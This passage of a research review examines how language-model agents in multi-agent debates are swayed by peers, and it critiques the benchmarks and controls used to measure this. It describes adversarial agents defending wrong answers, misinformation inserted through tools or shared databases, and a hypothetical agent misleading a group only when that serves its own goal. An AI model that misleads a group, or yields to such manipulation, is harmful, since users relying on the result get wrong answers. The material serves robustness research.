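These rates don't show how often a wrong peer would persuade other agents in an ordinary debate, because Hao and colleagues selected the 500 test cases for susceptibility. They drew the cases from questions on which GPT-4o agents had already seemed to drop a correct answer after reading their peers' reasoning.

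Another of their experiments shows how much this selection matters. It used 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly on their own. Three of the four peers then gave the same wrong answer, while the fourth gave the correct one. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in only 5.05% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.91%.

Another weakness of the four-way experiment is that the "previous answer" shown to GPT-4o matched its actual first answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the other 247, GPT-4o had originally chosen the same wrong answer that the peer was now supporting. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore just be GPT-4o returning to its original answer.

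The comparisons between rows are more informative than the rates themselves. A plausible wrong explanation misled all three models more often than generic text did, by 8.8 to 25.4 points. The explanation was also about 100 tokens longer, so length may account for part of the difference. Generic text had no consistent effect compared with a bare claim of correctness. It made GPT-4o more likely to choose the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, and made almost no difference to Qwen.

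A second version of the experiment, with different messages, included a control without a peer. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 8.2% of the time when nobody had suggested it and 63.6% of the time when a peer had. On these selected questions, the peer's message caused most of the wrong answers.

### Predicting and preventing harmful switches

If a program could predict which agents were about to make a harmful switch, it could step in. Hao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to make this prediction from nine facts available after the first round, such as an agent's confidence, the length of its reasoning and the number of other agents that shared its answer.

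The predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen agent that switches than to one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.804 at predicting which agents would adopt a peer's answer, but only 0.661 at predicting which would make a harmful switch.

The agent's confidence was little help. In a related test on agents known to be correct and stable on their own, facts about the peers' answers scored 0.789 by themselves, while the remaining facts, including confidence, scored 0.479. GPT-4o's reported confidence differed little between right and wrong answers, averaging 99.5 out of 100 when it was right and 97.2 when it was wrong.

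The researchers then tried telling agents to check their own reasoning first, and to switch only if they found a specific fault in their answer. Among the fifth of correct, stable agents at highest risk, this cut harmful switches from 52.7% to 39.1% and raised accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. But this was an easy test because every agent started with the correct answer, so anything that made agents less likely to switch would raise accuracy.

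A real system doesn't know which agents are correct. When Hao and colleagues gave the instruction to the fifth of all agents most likely to switch, the changes were:

| Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches | −1.44 points | −2.79 to −0.10 |
| Beneficial switches | −2.12 points | −4.33 to 0.00 |
| Switches between wrong answers | −5.48 points | −8.23 to −2.80 |
| Accuracy | −0.77 points | −3.46 to +2.02 |

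The instruction suppressed good and bad switches alike, so accuracy didn't improve.

### How far can the control be trusted?

How often a model changes its answer when alone depends heavily on the wording of the request. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider". The 37% rate on MMLU-Pro is therefore due partly to the prompt and partly to the use of only disputed questions. The comparison between the three conditions is more reliable because they all used the same request to reconsider.

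Chance is a more serious problem, because Hao and colleagues ran the no-peer condition only once for each answer. Suppose every agent had a 37% chance of changing its answer on any attempt, no matter what it read. Of the agents that kept their answers when alone, 37% would still change them on the next attempt, which is more than the 29.3% that met the strict definition of conformity. Some answers are much more settled than others, so chance probably explains far less, but a single attempt can't show how much less. Running the condition once can also undercount conformity, because an agent that happens to change its answer when alone can't count as conforming, even if a peer would have persuaded it.

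On GPQA Diamond, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of answers that changed without the other agents from 39% to 47%, but the conformity rate stayed between 26% and 29%. If conformity were mostly random variation, it should have risen too, so this result suggests that it isn't.

A better design repeats both conditions and subtracts one rate from the other. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this for eleven leading models by replaying the same conversations with and without an objection, which came from a user instead of a peer. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection. Without this control, those changes would have been attributed to the user.

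The need for a control also varies widely between models. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers when alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%, though the figures aren't directly comparable because each model had its own set of disputed questions. Showing Qwen3-Plus its peers' answers reduced its changes to 47.83%. The strict definition covers only answers that were stable alone, which is about a quarter of Qwen3-Plus's answers and may be the ones it was most confident in.

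As the Qwen3-Plus result suggests, peers can influence an agent without making it change more often. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven different models judge whether pieces of code were correct. The models changed 10% to 12% of their verdicts in the second round, whether they saw their peers' full arguments, only their peers' verdicts, made-up verdicts or nothing. But when Shu showed them random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes went towards whichever verdict was in the majority, an influence that comparing the rates alone would miss.

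Shu's experiment also extends the no-peer control to groups of different models, which Hao and colleagues didn't test. Before the second round, the seven models were unanimous on 43.2% of the code samples. When they looked again without any peer information, this rose to 83.6%, an increase about four-fifths as large as the one a full debate produced. Most of the increase therefore didn't require a debate. However, this comparison covers only 280 of the original 600 samples, mainly because at least one model often gave an unreadable response, and this happened most on the samples the models disagreed about.

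Hao and colleagues also studied only one round of exposure to peers. Batra and colleagues ran debates and a matching no-peer control for twelve rounds, and the difference kept mattering. Among groups of three agents that had started out divided, 94% to 99% were unanimous at the end of a debate, compared with about 36% when the agents reconsidered alone. To measure how much independent judgement was left, they calculated

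$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. Three fully independent agents count as 3, and three that are always right or wrong together count as 1. After twelve rounds on these divided questions, the debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07, and the agents working alone as 1.70 to 2.10. In shorter, three-round debates, all three agents settled on the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the control. A single round may therefore understate how far errors can spread.

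Hao and colleagues' agents may also have been easier to persuade because, unlike agents in a standard peer debate, they saw their own earlier answer without the reasoning behind it. In one condition, they also saw all of their peers' reasoning.

Finally, a no-peer control shows that something in the peers' messages changed the answer, but not that the agent was deferring to its peers. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, gave six small open models a question they had answered correctly, then inserted six lines of text before asking again. The table shows how often the models switched to a wrong answer:

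| Text before the second attempt | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six statements of a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect came from seeing a wrong answer repeated, and attributing that answer to ordinary people didn't increase the effect. "Conformity" may therefore be a misleading name for what Hao and colleagues measured. Hiding who said what would do little to protect these models if they could still see the repeated wrong answer.

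### What earlier results lose without it

Many earlier studies of peer influence only compare an agent's first answer with its answer after reading its peers' responses, so they can't separate the peers' effect from changes that would have happened anyway. This limitation applies to the harmful switches Wynn and colleagues counted, and to BenchForm, which compares answers given with peers to a single set given without them.

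The missing control matters less for some of these results. Ko and colleagues found that, among five peer agents, a third adversarial agent did more damage than the first two combined. The number of peers and the instructions stayed the same throughout, so a general tendency to change answers can't easily explain the difference.

The study by Laustsen and colleagues falls in between. They asked each question ten times, so random variation is unlikely to explain the large shifts they found. But they never asked a model to reconsider alone, so some models that appear easy to persuade might change their answers whenever they get a second chance. Models hardly ever changed their answers when the peer agreed with them. This suggests that a second chance had little effect by itself, although the peer's agreement may also have made the models less likely to change.

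The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four open models the answers of six simulated peers. Six wrong peers raised the harmful switch rate by 47.3 points, while six correct peers raised the beneficial switch rate by only 18.8. But the baseline was a divided group of peers, in which three gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers after seeing this group, in which the correct answer was already the most common, so six correct peers had less room to raise the rate.

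Hu and Qu used the same pool of questions and included all four of those models, but they also measured what happened when a model double-checked its answer without peers. Compared with that baseline, six wrong peers with names and conversational messages raised harmful switches by 56.5 points, and six correct ones raised beneficial switches by 55.8 points. The two studies chose their wrong answers differently, so they don't match exactly. Still, the apparent bias towards being misled almost disappears when the baseline is a model with no peers.

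## What can multiple-choice tests show, and what do they miss?

Multiple-choice tests can show how often agents change their answers, in which direction, and, with the right control, whether other agents caused the change. They show much less about debates without a preset list of answers, or debates where the right answer is partly a matter of judgement. Random guessing, faulty answer keys and scoring rules can also produce changes as large as some effects that researchers attribute to persuasion.

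### Why researchers use the format

According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quicker and more objective alternative to marking essays. Debate researchers use them for much the same reason, since automatic marking makes large experiments practical. Li, Liu and Yuen ran 6,925 debates in which three agents each answered four times, and no person or model had to grade the roughly 83,000 answers.

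Multiple-choice questions also include wrong answers that an adversarial agent can defend. An experimenter can assign the same wrong answer in every run, so a difference between two models isn't caused by the adversary choosing a different one each time.

Multiple-choice tests also make it easy to track when an agent switches answers. If an agent answers D, B, B and D over four rounds and the correct answer is D, it made one harmful switch and one beneficial switch. With essays, the experimenter would first have to decide whether a reworded answer counted as a new one. Researchers can also save the letters and apply a new voting rule to old debates without running the models again.

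### Guessing and random switches

A correct letter doesn't prove that an agent knew the answer. If an agent knows a share $k$ of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

Mistral-7B scored 34.0% on MMLU when Wynn and colleagues tested it alone. If it either knew an answer or guessed at random among the four options, it knew 12% of the answers and guessed another 22% correctly, so nearly two-thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that gives up a lucky guess has not been talked out of something it knew. This estimate is rough because real models often have partial knowledge, but lucky guesses clearly make up a larger share of correct answers when weak models face hard questions.

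Random changes cause a different problem. Suppose an agent is 80% accurate on four-option questions. It then goes through them again and picks a letter at random on 10% of them, without seeing anything from another agent. As a share of all questions, its switches are

$$\text{harmful} = 0.80 \times 0.10 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 6\%$$

$$\text{beneficial} = 0.20 \times 0.10 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.5\%$$

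The agent makes twelve times as many harmful switches as beneficial ones, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 74.5%. If a peer had argued with it before the second attempt, these switches could easily look like the result of persuasion.

Part of the imbalance arises because the agent had four times as many correct answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. Dividing by the starting totals removes that part and gives a harmful switch rate of 7.5% and a beneficial switch rate of 2.5%. The remaining factor of three comes from the number of options, since a random letter is three times as likely to be wrong as right. With ten options, as in most of MMLU-Pro, the factor would be nine:

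| Options per question | Harmful switches | Beneficial switches | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 0.5% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |

Counting only switches to the adversarial agent's option reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With four options, a third of the random harmful switches would still go to that option, and with two options, all of them would.

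Some kinds of randomness don't lower accuracy. If the agent reworked the same 10% of questions from scratch with its usual 80% accuracy, harmful and beneficial switches would each occur on 1.6% of all questions, so its average score wouldn't change. A no-peer control is useful because it measures whichever kind a model has.

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) describes three other ways exam-setters can deal with guessing: subtracting marks for wrong answers while allowing test-takers to abstain, asking for a confidence score for each option, and having test-takers cross out options until they are unsure. On a four-option question, a penalty of one-third of a mark makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. In a debate, a forced choice can make an agent that has merely become unsure look identical to one that has adopted a wrong answer, and any of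 these methods could help distinguish them.

### The order of the options

Models can favour an option because of its position in the list. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analysed the answers of 189 language models to 31,554 questions. Their statistical method estimates each model's preference for particular positions, along with how it falls back on hard questions. It predicted unseen answers better than methods that record only whether an answer is right. (Several features of the method could explain this, so the result doesn't show how much position matters by itself.)

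A model's preference for option A could look like persuasion in a debate where the adversarial agent defends A, or like resistance where A is correct. Shuffling the options spreads this effect across questions, and using the same order in a debate and its control keeps the order from causing a difference between them. In the MMLU test by Zhao and colleagues, the correct answer was always A, so the effect was not spread across questions.

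Fei and colleagues also found that knowing which wrong option a model chose roughly doubled the statistical information a question gave about the model's ability. Debate researchers should therefore record which option each agent chose, not just whether it was correct. Otherwise they can't tell whether an agent switched to the adversarial agent's answer or to a different wrong answer.

### Answering without the question

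Some models can pick the correct option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to do this, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. The table also gives the share of questions that Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, found online:

| Question set | Expected from guessing | Correct from the options alone | Found online |
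|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 45% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 50% | 83% | 47% |

(The first two TruthfulQA figures are for its revised two-option version.)

The options-only scores show how much information the options contain about the correct answer, not how much of it an ordinary agent uses. Without special training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. An agent that can see the question may not use these clues at all.

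Answering correctly without seeing the question isn't always a flaw, either. Balepur and colleagues give an example whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink container, which is a shallow trick. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling, which requires some of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

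To separate the two, they had three leading models answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. They counted a shortcut only when the models got the answer right but guessed a different question. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of questions with an apparent shortcut from 83% to 6%. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, 12% of questions had a shortcut by this measure.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can do well when they see only the answer options, sometimes by using shallow clues and sometimes by making sensible inferences. In one case, a model chose the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers made the options more alike, it could no longer find the answer without the question.

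Shortcuts could make agents in a debate test seem less or more resistant to misleading arguments than they are. An agent that chose an answer because it was the odd one out has no real argument for it, so it may abandon that answer easily. But an adversarial agent may also have to defend an option that looks obviously wrong, which would make the honest agents seem more resistant.

### Two versions of TruthfulQA

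TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version has a well-known shortcut, which is to pick the option that is least like the others. Each question has one correct answer and several wrong ones, some of which are paraphrases of one another. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Three of the four options involve drugs, so someone who has never heard the song can pick the fourth, the loss of innocence in children, and be right.

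Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, estimated that simple rules like this could reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden. (A working version got about 67%.)

In *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a version that has one correct and one wrong answer per question, similar in length and format where possible. Models performed similarly on the old and new versions, though nearly all did better with two options. Evans and colleagues inferred from this that models had not been exploiting the extra options much. They may be right, but the evidence is fairly weak, because removing wrong options makes a question easier anyway.

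The new version has shortcuts too. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that 25% of the true answers in it open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. True answers also tend to be longer and contain more hedging. A simple classifier using six such surface features told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. The researchers then removed the pairs in which these features most clearly revealed the true answer. On the remaining 476 of the 790 pairs, the classifier's accuracy was 52.2%, close to chance, and the ranking of 14 models stayed much the same.

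A shortcut in the question set doesn't always affect a debate. In Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, a model wrote a new explanation for each side, so the original wording may have had little effect on the judge. Shortcuts are more likely to affect peer debate, because the agents usually choose directly between the original options.

### Memorised questions and faulty keys

A question that appears online may also be in a model's training data. The table above probably understates how many questions are online, since the automated search often missed questions that people could find. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on the questions found online and 75% on the rest. Memorisation could explain the gap, but questions on revision websites may also cover more familiar material. TruthfulQA showed no such advantage, with 76% on questions found online and 78% on the rest.

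An agent might be hard to argue out of a memorised answer, which would make the system look more robust than it would be on new questions. Or it might remember the answer without the reasoning behind it and have little to say when others disagree. None of these comparisons shows which effect is larger.

Faulty questions are a more direct problem, particularly in MMLU-Pro, which Li, Liu and Yuen, Ko and colleagues, and Hao and colleagues all used. Its creators took questions from MMLU and other sources and had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong options. Balepur and colleagues estimate that 22% of MMLU-Pro questions have a "wrong" option that is actually correct, up from 10% in MMLU. The share with implausible wrong options also rose, from 7% to 17%. (Model graders produced these estimates, and they agreed with people only moderately well on writing errors, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

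One example is a question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key lists "zero", but another option, "does not change", means the same thing. The scoring counts a move from the first to the second as a harmful switch, even though both answers are correct. An adversarial agent assigned to defend "does not change" would be arguing for a correct answer.

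If an experimenter randomly assigns an adversarial agent one of nine options marked wrong, and one of the nine is actually correct on 22% of questions, the agent would get a correct option only about 2% of the time. Switches between honest agents are a bigger concern, because agents that know the subject will be drawn to both correct options. Tests that use only disputed questions, as Hao and colleagues' main experiment did, probably have a higher proportion of questions with two correct options than the full set.

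Asking a model to rewrite flawed questions doesn't reliably fix them. When Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite TruthfulQA questions to remove their writing errors, the share with at least two errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten questions contained a new error.

### Ties and unreadable answers

Even with perfect questions, the experimenter has to identify which letter each response chose and combine those letters into a group answer. The publicly available debate records from Li, Liu and Yuen show how much these steps can affect the results.

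The records cover 1,620 debates, each with a majority count at the start and another at the end. Of these 3,240 counts, 321 (9.9%) were ties that the program settled alphabetically, so the group's official answer depended on the order of the options. At least one tie occurred in 290 debates, or almost 18%.

The program that reads the answers, called a parser, first looks for a phrase such as "Final Answer: B". If it finds none, it takes the last valid letter. This fallback rule can misread a debate, where an agent might end by explaining why a peer's answer is wrong. Without the rule, the parser could label only 957 of the 1,620 debates, and 55 of those (5.7%) changed category. For comparison, 3.7% of the full set of 6,925 debates ended in collapse, so the choice of parser can matter as much as the effect researchers want to measure.

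The rule for ties can affect whether peers seem to help. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues started agents from the same first answers, then showed each agent either every agent's response or only its own. When ties counted as wrong, the groups whose agents saw only their own responses did worse in all twelve tests of 2,000 questions each, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points. But these groups also left more ties, because their agents had less reason to converge.

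Li and colleagues then gave partial credit for ties that included the correct answer, with half a mark for a two-way tie and a third for a three-way tie. The average gap shrank to about 0.6 points, and the groups without peers did slightly better in two tests. The difference remained statistically significant in seven of the twelve tests, so peers probably did help a little, but most of the apparent benefit came from settling on one answer.

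### What the format leaves out

A multiple-choice test can miss harm that doesn't change the chosen option. Suppose a group correctly concludes that a drug treats an illness, but an adversarial agent persuades it to leave a dangerous side effect out of its explanation. If the question only asks which drug works, the group still gets full marks, even though its explanation could badly mislead someone relying on it.

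Some questions don't have a single correct answer. Researchers can measure whether agents change their positions on a moral or political question, as Qian did, but they can't label the change harmful without taking a side. Partial credit could help when several answers are defensible, although someone would still have to decide how much to give each one.

Most of these tests also stop agents from looking anything up. *MADBench* showed that documents can support an honest agent or mislead it, so a closed-book test could make debate look more or less robust than it would be in practice.

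In longer tasks, one persuaded agent can cause errors well after the discussion ends. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* that a wrong friction estimate for a pipe could affect the choice of pump and then the design of the whole system. Multiple-choice tests can't measure this effect because the task ends with the answer.

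The least realistic part of these tests may be the adversary, which defends an arbitrary wrong option on every question. An agent pursuing its own goal could be helpful on most questions and mislead the group only when that served the goal. It might also try to bring about an action rather than a wrong answer, such as the payment in *MADBench*'s banking task. A low attack success rate on exam questions is weak evidence that debate would withstand either kind of attack.

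### Other kinds of test

The most direct alternative is to remove the options. Chandak and colleagues had models answer in their own words, then used another model to check whether each response matched a reference answer. They used Scott's $\pi$ to measure how well each grading method agreed with correct grading, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On a set of maths problems, even a small matching model scored 0.97, while multiple-choice grading scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the correct options for problems they couldn't solve without seeing the options.

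This method can be as cheap to run as multiple choice, because models tend to write shorter responses when they have no options to compare. But many exam questions are too vague without their options, and removing those questions cut the question sets by more than half. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or several answers at once. A debate would need the matcher repeatedly, to decide whether two agents agree, whether a reworded answer counts as a changed one, and which answer won the vote.

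Logic puzzles remove doubts about the answer key. For *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) created 1,800 puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies can do either. In one of them, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. If neither is the spy, both must be knights. If Rachel were a knave, her statement would be false, so Violet would have to be a knight, but a knight could not falsely say that Rachel is telling the truth.

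In these puzzles, agents debate one character at a time and can revise only that character's role, so researchers can see where an error enters. Guessing also helps less than on a multiple-choice test, because a puzzle with four characters and exactly one spy has 32 possible solutions. Wu and colleagues found that majority pressure suppressed independent correction. Multiple-choice studies have found much the same, and this agreement makes it less likely that faulty questions explain their result. But the puzzles contain no outside evidence or disputed facts, and these debates had no adversarial agents.

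In the main test from Wiesmeier and colleagues' engineering problems, a leader must calculate the pressure lost by water flowing through a pipe, while an adviser recommends a formula with 25 where the correct number is 64. The right answer is 0.32 pascals, and the adviser's formula gives 0.125. The leader can accept the wrong advice, reject it, or reach no decision. With GPT-4o mini as leader, the adviser misled it in 43% of runs, even though the leader's instructions included a warning that the advice would be misleading.

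The adviser's mistake can also be obvious or subtle. On a problem about how far a beam would bend, the adviser misled the leader less than 10% of the time by using the formula for the wrong shape of beam, but significantly more often by using the right shape with its axes swapped. On a simple division problem, the adviser misled the leader in half of the runs, apparently because the leader took the wrong number for a rounded version of the right one. Multiple-choice scoring would count that slip and a completely wrong method as the same mistake.

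A model could resist the adviser and still get the problem wrong. In the pipe test, GPT-4o was never misled but gave the correct answer only 62% of the time. The study is also narrower than its run counts suggest, because each setting repeats one problem about 30 times. The results therefore measure how reliably a model handles that problem, not how well it would do on engineering problems in general.

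Li, Mi and colleagues (2025) move further from the exam format in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their MisinfoTask contains 108 realistic tasks, each with four to eight plausible but false arguments. One agent plans the work, several others choose whom to talk to, and a final agent writes up the result. The experimenters insert the false arguments through an agent's instructions, a tool or a shared database.

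Across these attacks, the average task success rate fell from 87.5% to 67.7%. A separate score for how far the final result served the misinformation's goal, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 1.28 to 4.71. Both scores are useful because a system can fail at a task without adopting the false claim. But both depend on a model judge, and neither shows which agent was persuaded or when. In these tasks, misinformation means claims that contradict a model's existing knowledge, so the results don't cover falsehoods an agent can't recognise.

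None of these tests alone can replace multiple choice. A researcher could use multiple-choice questions to measure precisely how often agents switch answers, then check whether the same system resists misleading arguments on a smaller set of open-ended tasks.

### What a sound test should report

- The number of different questions, the number of repeated runs of each, and a margin of error that doesn't treat repeats as new questions.
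- The number of options, how the experimenter ordered them, and whether that order stayed the same in the control.
- The count of every kind of change, including switches between wrong answers and responses with no readable answer.
- How often the same changes occur in a no-peer control.
- The rules for ties and for reading answers, with the results under at least one reasonable alternative.
- How the experimenter chose the adversarial agent's answer, and how often the agent actually defended it.
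- A check by hand of a sample of harmful switches, to see how many went to an answer that was really wrong.

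## Can a system resist bad arguments without ignoring good ones?

Returning each group's first vote in the debates run by Li and colleagues would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections. (These two figures cover the 6,525 debates among four small models that the researchers ran themselves. The other 400 of their 6,925 debates had only two collapses.)

It is easy to make a system resist bad arguments if it can ignore good ones too. Resisting bad arguments while still accepting good ones is harder, though some defences partly manage it. The best results so far come from training models on both good and bad persuasion. Researchers tested most of the other defences without an agent that argues for a wrong answer.

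### What a prevented collapse is worth

Li and colleagues score a defence by its net utility:

$$U = w_{\text{coll}} \times \text{collapses prevented} - w_{\text{corr}} \times \text{corrections lost}$$

With both weights set to 1, always returning the first vote scores 251 − 804 = −553. Equal weights make sense if only getting the right answer matters, because a collapse and a missed correction both produce a wrong answer. A collapse caused by an attacker could deserve more weight, since the attacker may have chosen an especially harmful wrong answer.

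The policy breaks even when preventing a collapse is worth 804 / 251 = 3.2 times as much as keeping a correction. If a collapse counts double, the score is still −302, and if it counts four times as much, the score is +200. The break-even point also varies a lot between models:

| Model | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Net, equal weights | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 98 | −12 | 1.1 |
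| Phi-4-mini | 112 | 174 | −62 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 461 | −411 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 71 | −68 | 23.7 |

Even a slight preference for avoiding collapses would justify keeping the first vote with Llama, but only a very strong one would justify it with Qwen3-4B.

Given the same totals, a defence would improve accuracy on debates like these only if it were more than 3.2 times as likely to block a collapse as a correction. For example, a defence that blocked 80% of collapses and 10% of corrections would prevent about 201 collapses and lose about 80 corrections, raising accuracy by almost 2 points. If it blocked 30% of corrections instead, it would lose about 241 of them and accuracy would fall. An adversarial agent would probably cause more collapses, so a defence could be less selective and still improve accuracy.

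### Deciding when to ignore the debate

A program could return the first vote instead of the debate's answer only when a debate looks risky. Li and colleagues first tried to judge the risk from how easily agents changed their answers in tests before the debate. They tuned this rule on three models at a time and applied it to the fourth. No version that overruled any debates improved the results on the tuning models, so the rule they ended up with always kept the debate's answer.

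The first round of debate seemed more informative, since 149 of the 253 collapses began there. On a separate sample of 1,255 debates with many collapses, two rules based on the first round both gained:

| When to return the first vote | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the majority changed in the first round | 74 | 56 | +18 |
| If a learned first-round rule says so | 59 | 42 | +17 |
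| Always | 129 | 97 | +32 |

Ignoring every debate did better than using either rule. Collapses made up 57% of the outcomes that the first rule would have reversed, 58% of those that the second would have reversed, and 57% of the whole sample. The rules were therefore almost no better than chance at picking out the bad debates. They gained because this sample had more collapses than corrections.

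The sample is also unusual because all 129 collapses came from four Qwen models. Most of these models' responses stopped before stating a final answer, apparently because of a length limit, so the parser guessed one. When the researchers reran those models with thinking mode off, the whole sample had 22 collapses and 23 corrections, and the two rules scored −1 and +3.

### Predicting which models will collapse

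Li and colleagues also designed a screen to find models prone to collapse. They ask a model a question and then challenge its answer in eight ways. The counterargument is weak, moderate, strong or very strong, and it comes either alone or with a note that most other participants agree with it. The model's score is the share of challenges that make it change its answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often in debate, but Llama's correct majorities collapsed about four times as often. The screen showed a difference that the revision rates in debate did not, as Sonnet changed its answer 45% of the time and Llama 77%. In an earlier run of these tests, the models differed mainly in how often they kept correct answers. Sonnet gave up 39% of its correct answers and Llama 76%, while Sonnet corrected 16% of its wrong answers and Llama 13%.

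Across seven model families, the screen's ranking closely matched the ranking by collapse rate, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But the accuracy of the group's first vote did almost as well (−0.82) and takes no extra work to measure. Once the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the screen's remaining contribution wasn't statistically significant. The two measures ranked different models as riskier in 26 of 91 pairs. The screen was right in 14 of these and accuracy in 11, with one tie.

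The screen is also a poor guide to individual debates. Disagreement among the agents' first answers was a better warning sign, with an AUC of 0.878 against 0.707 for the screen. The full version of the screen also needs more model responses than the debates themselves. On 200 questions, it needs 16,200, compared with about 3,000 for running the debates and 1,800 for the light version of the screen.

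Having a model reason for longer reduces both collapses and corrections. When Li and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium, the collapse rate fell from 3.1% to 2.2% and the correction rate from 16.0% to 12.2%. Final accuracy still rose, from 73.3% to 77.0%, because more groups started out right.

### Hiding who said what

Instructions alone have done little to make agents more selective. Promising them a reward for correct answers didn't reduce harmful switches, and telling them to switch only if they found a specific fault reduced helpful and harmful switches alike. Other defences change what agents read, how the system counts their answers, or the models themselves.

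A standard debate prompt tells an agent which of the earlier answers is its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested what happens without those labels. They extended the bag-of-balls model from their earlier paper, *Debate or Vote*, so that an agent can add more balls for a peer's answer ($w_{\text{peer}}$) than for its own ($w_{\text{self}}$), or fewer. When the agent and one peer disagree, the model gives

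$$P(\text{adopt peer's}) - P(\text{keep own}) = \frac{a_{\text{peer}} - a_{\text{self}}}{S} + \frac{w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}}}{S}$$

where $a_{\text{peer}}$ and $a_{\text{self}}$ are the balls already in the bag for each answer and $S$ is the total after the update. The first term reflects what the agent already believed and the second its bias towards one source. Without labels, the second term should disappear.

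On medical questions from MMLU, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Hiding the labels that showed whose answer was whose changed these rates to 51.2% and 48.8%. The models deferred too much to peers in 18 of 20 comparisons, but Mistral-7B favored its own answers too much on GSM8K, where hiding the labels raised the rate at which it adopted a peer's answer from 23.3% to 30.2%.

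An even split doesn't show that an agent is judging the arguments well, because an agent that picked at random would also produce one. The switch rates are more informative. In disagreements where one of the two answers was right, hiding the labels cut Qwen2.5-32B's harmful switch rate on the medical questions by 64.3% and its beneficial switch rate by 14.9%. When copies of the same model disagree like this, the two kinds of switch should have about the same number of chances to occur. Hiding the labels therefore prevents more harmful switches than beneficial ones, unless beneficial switches were originally more than 4.3 times as common (64.3 / 14.9).

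The method needs no training and no extra model calls, so it's easy to try. Choi and colleagues focus on individual switches in their main results, so it isn't clear how much the group's final vote improved. Their main experiments also had no adversarial agent. Hiding the labels can stop an agent from deferring to its peers too readily, but it doesn't help the agent work out which argument is sound.

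### Masking doubtful messages

Another approach is to remove messages that look wrong before the next round begins. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this. In one, the model labels each message as right, wrong or uncertain, and the program removes the ones that fail. In the other, the program keeps only the message with the lowest perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text.

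They justify the method with a simple formula, in which an agent that has read $N$ wrong messages answers correctly with probability $e^{-\alpha N}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the chance is 61% after one wrong message and 37% after two. With no wrong messages it is 100% for any $\alpha$, so in this model removing them always helps. The formula leaves out the main risk, that the program might remove a correct message.

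The experiments gave mixed results. This table shows accuracy on GSM8K for groups of three agents, compared with a vote over six separate answers:

| Model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Masking by label | Masking by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
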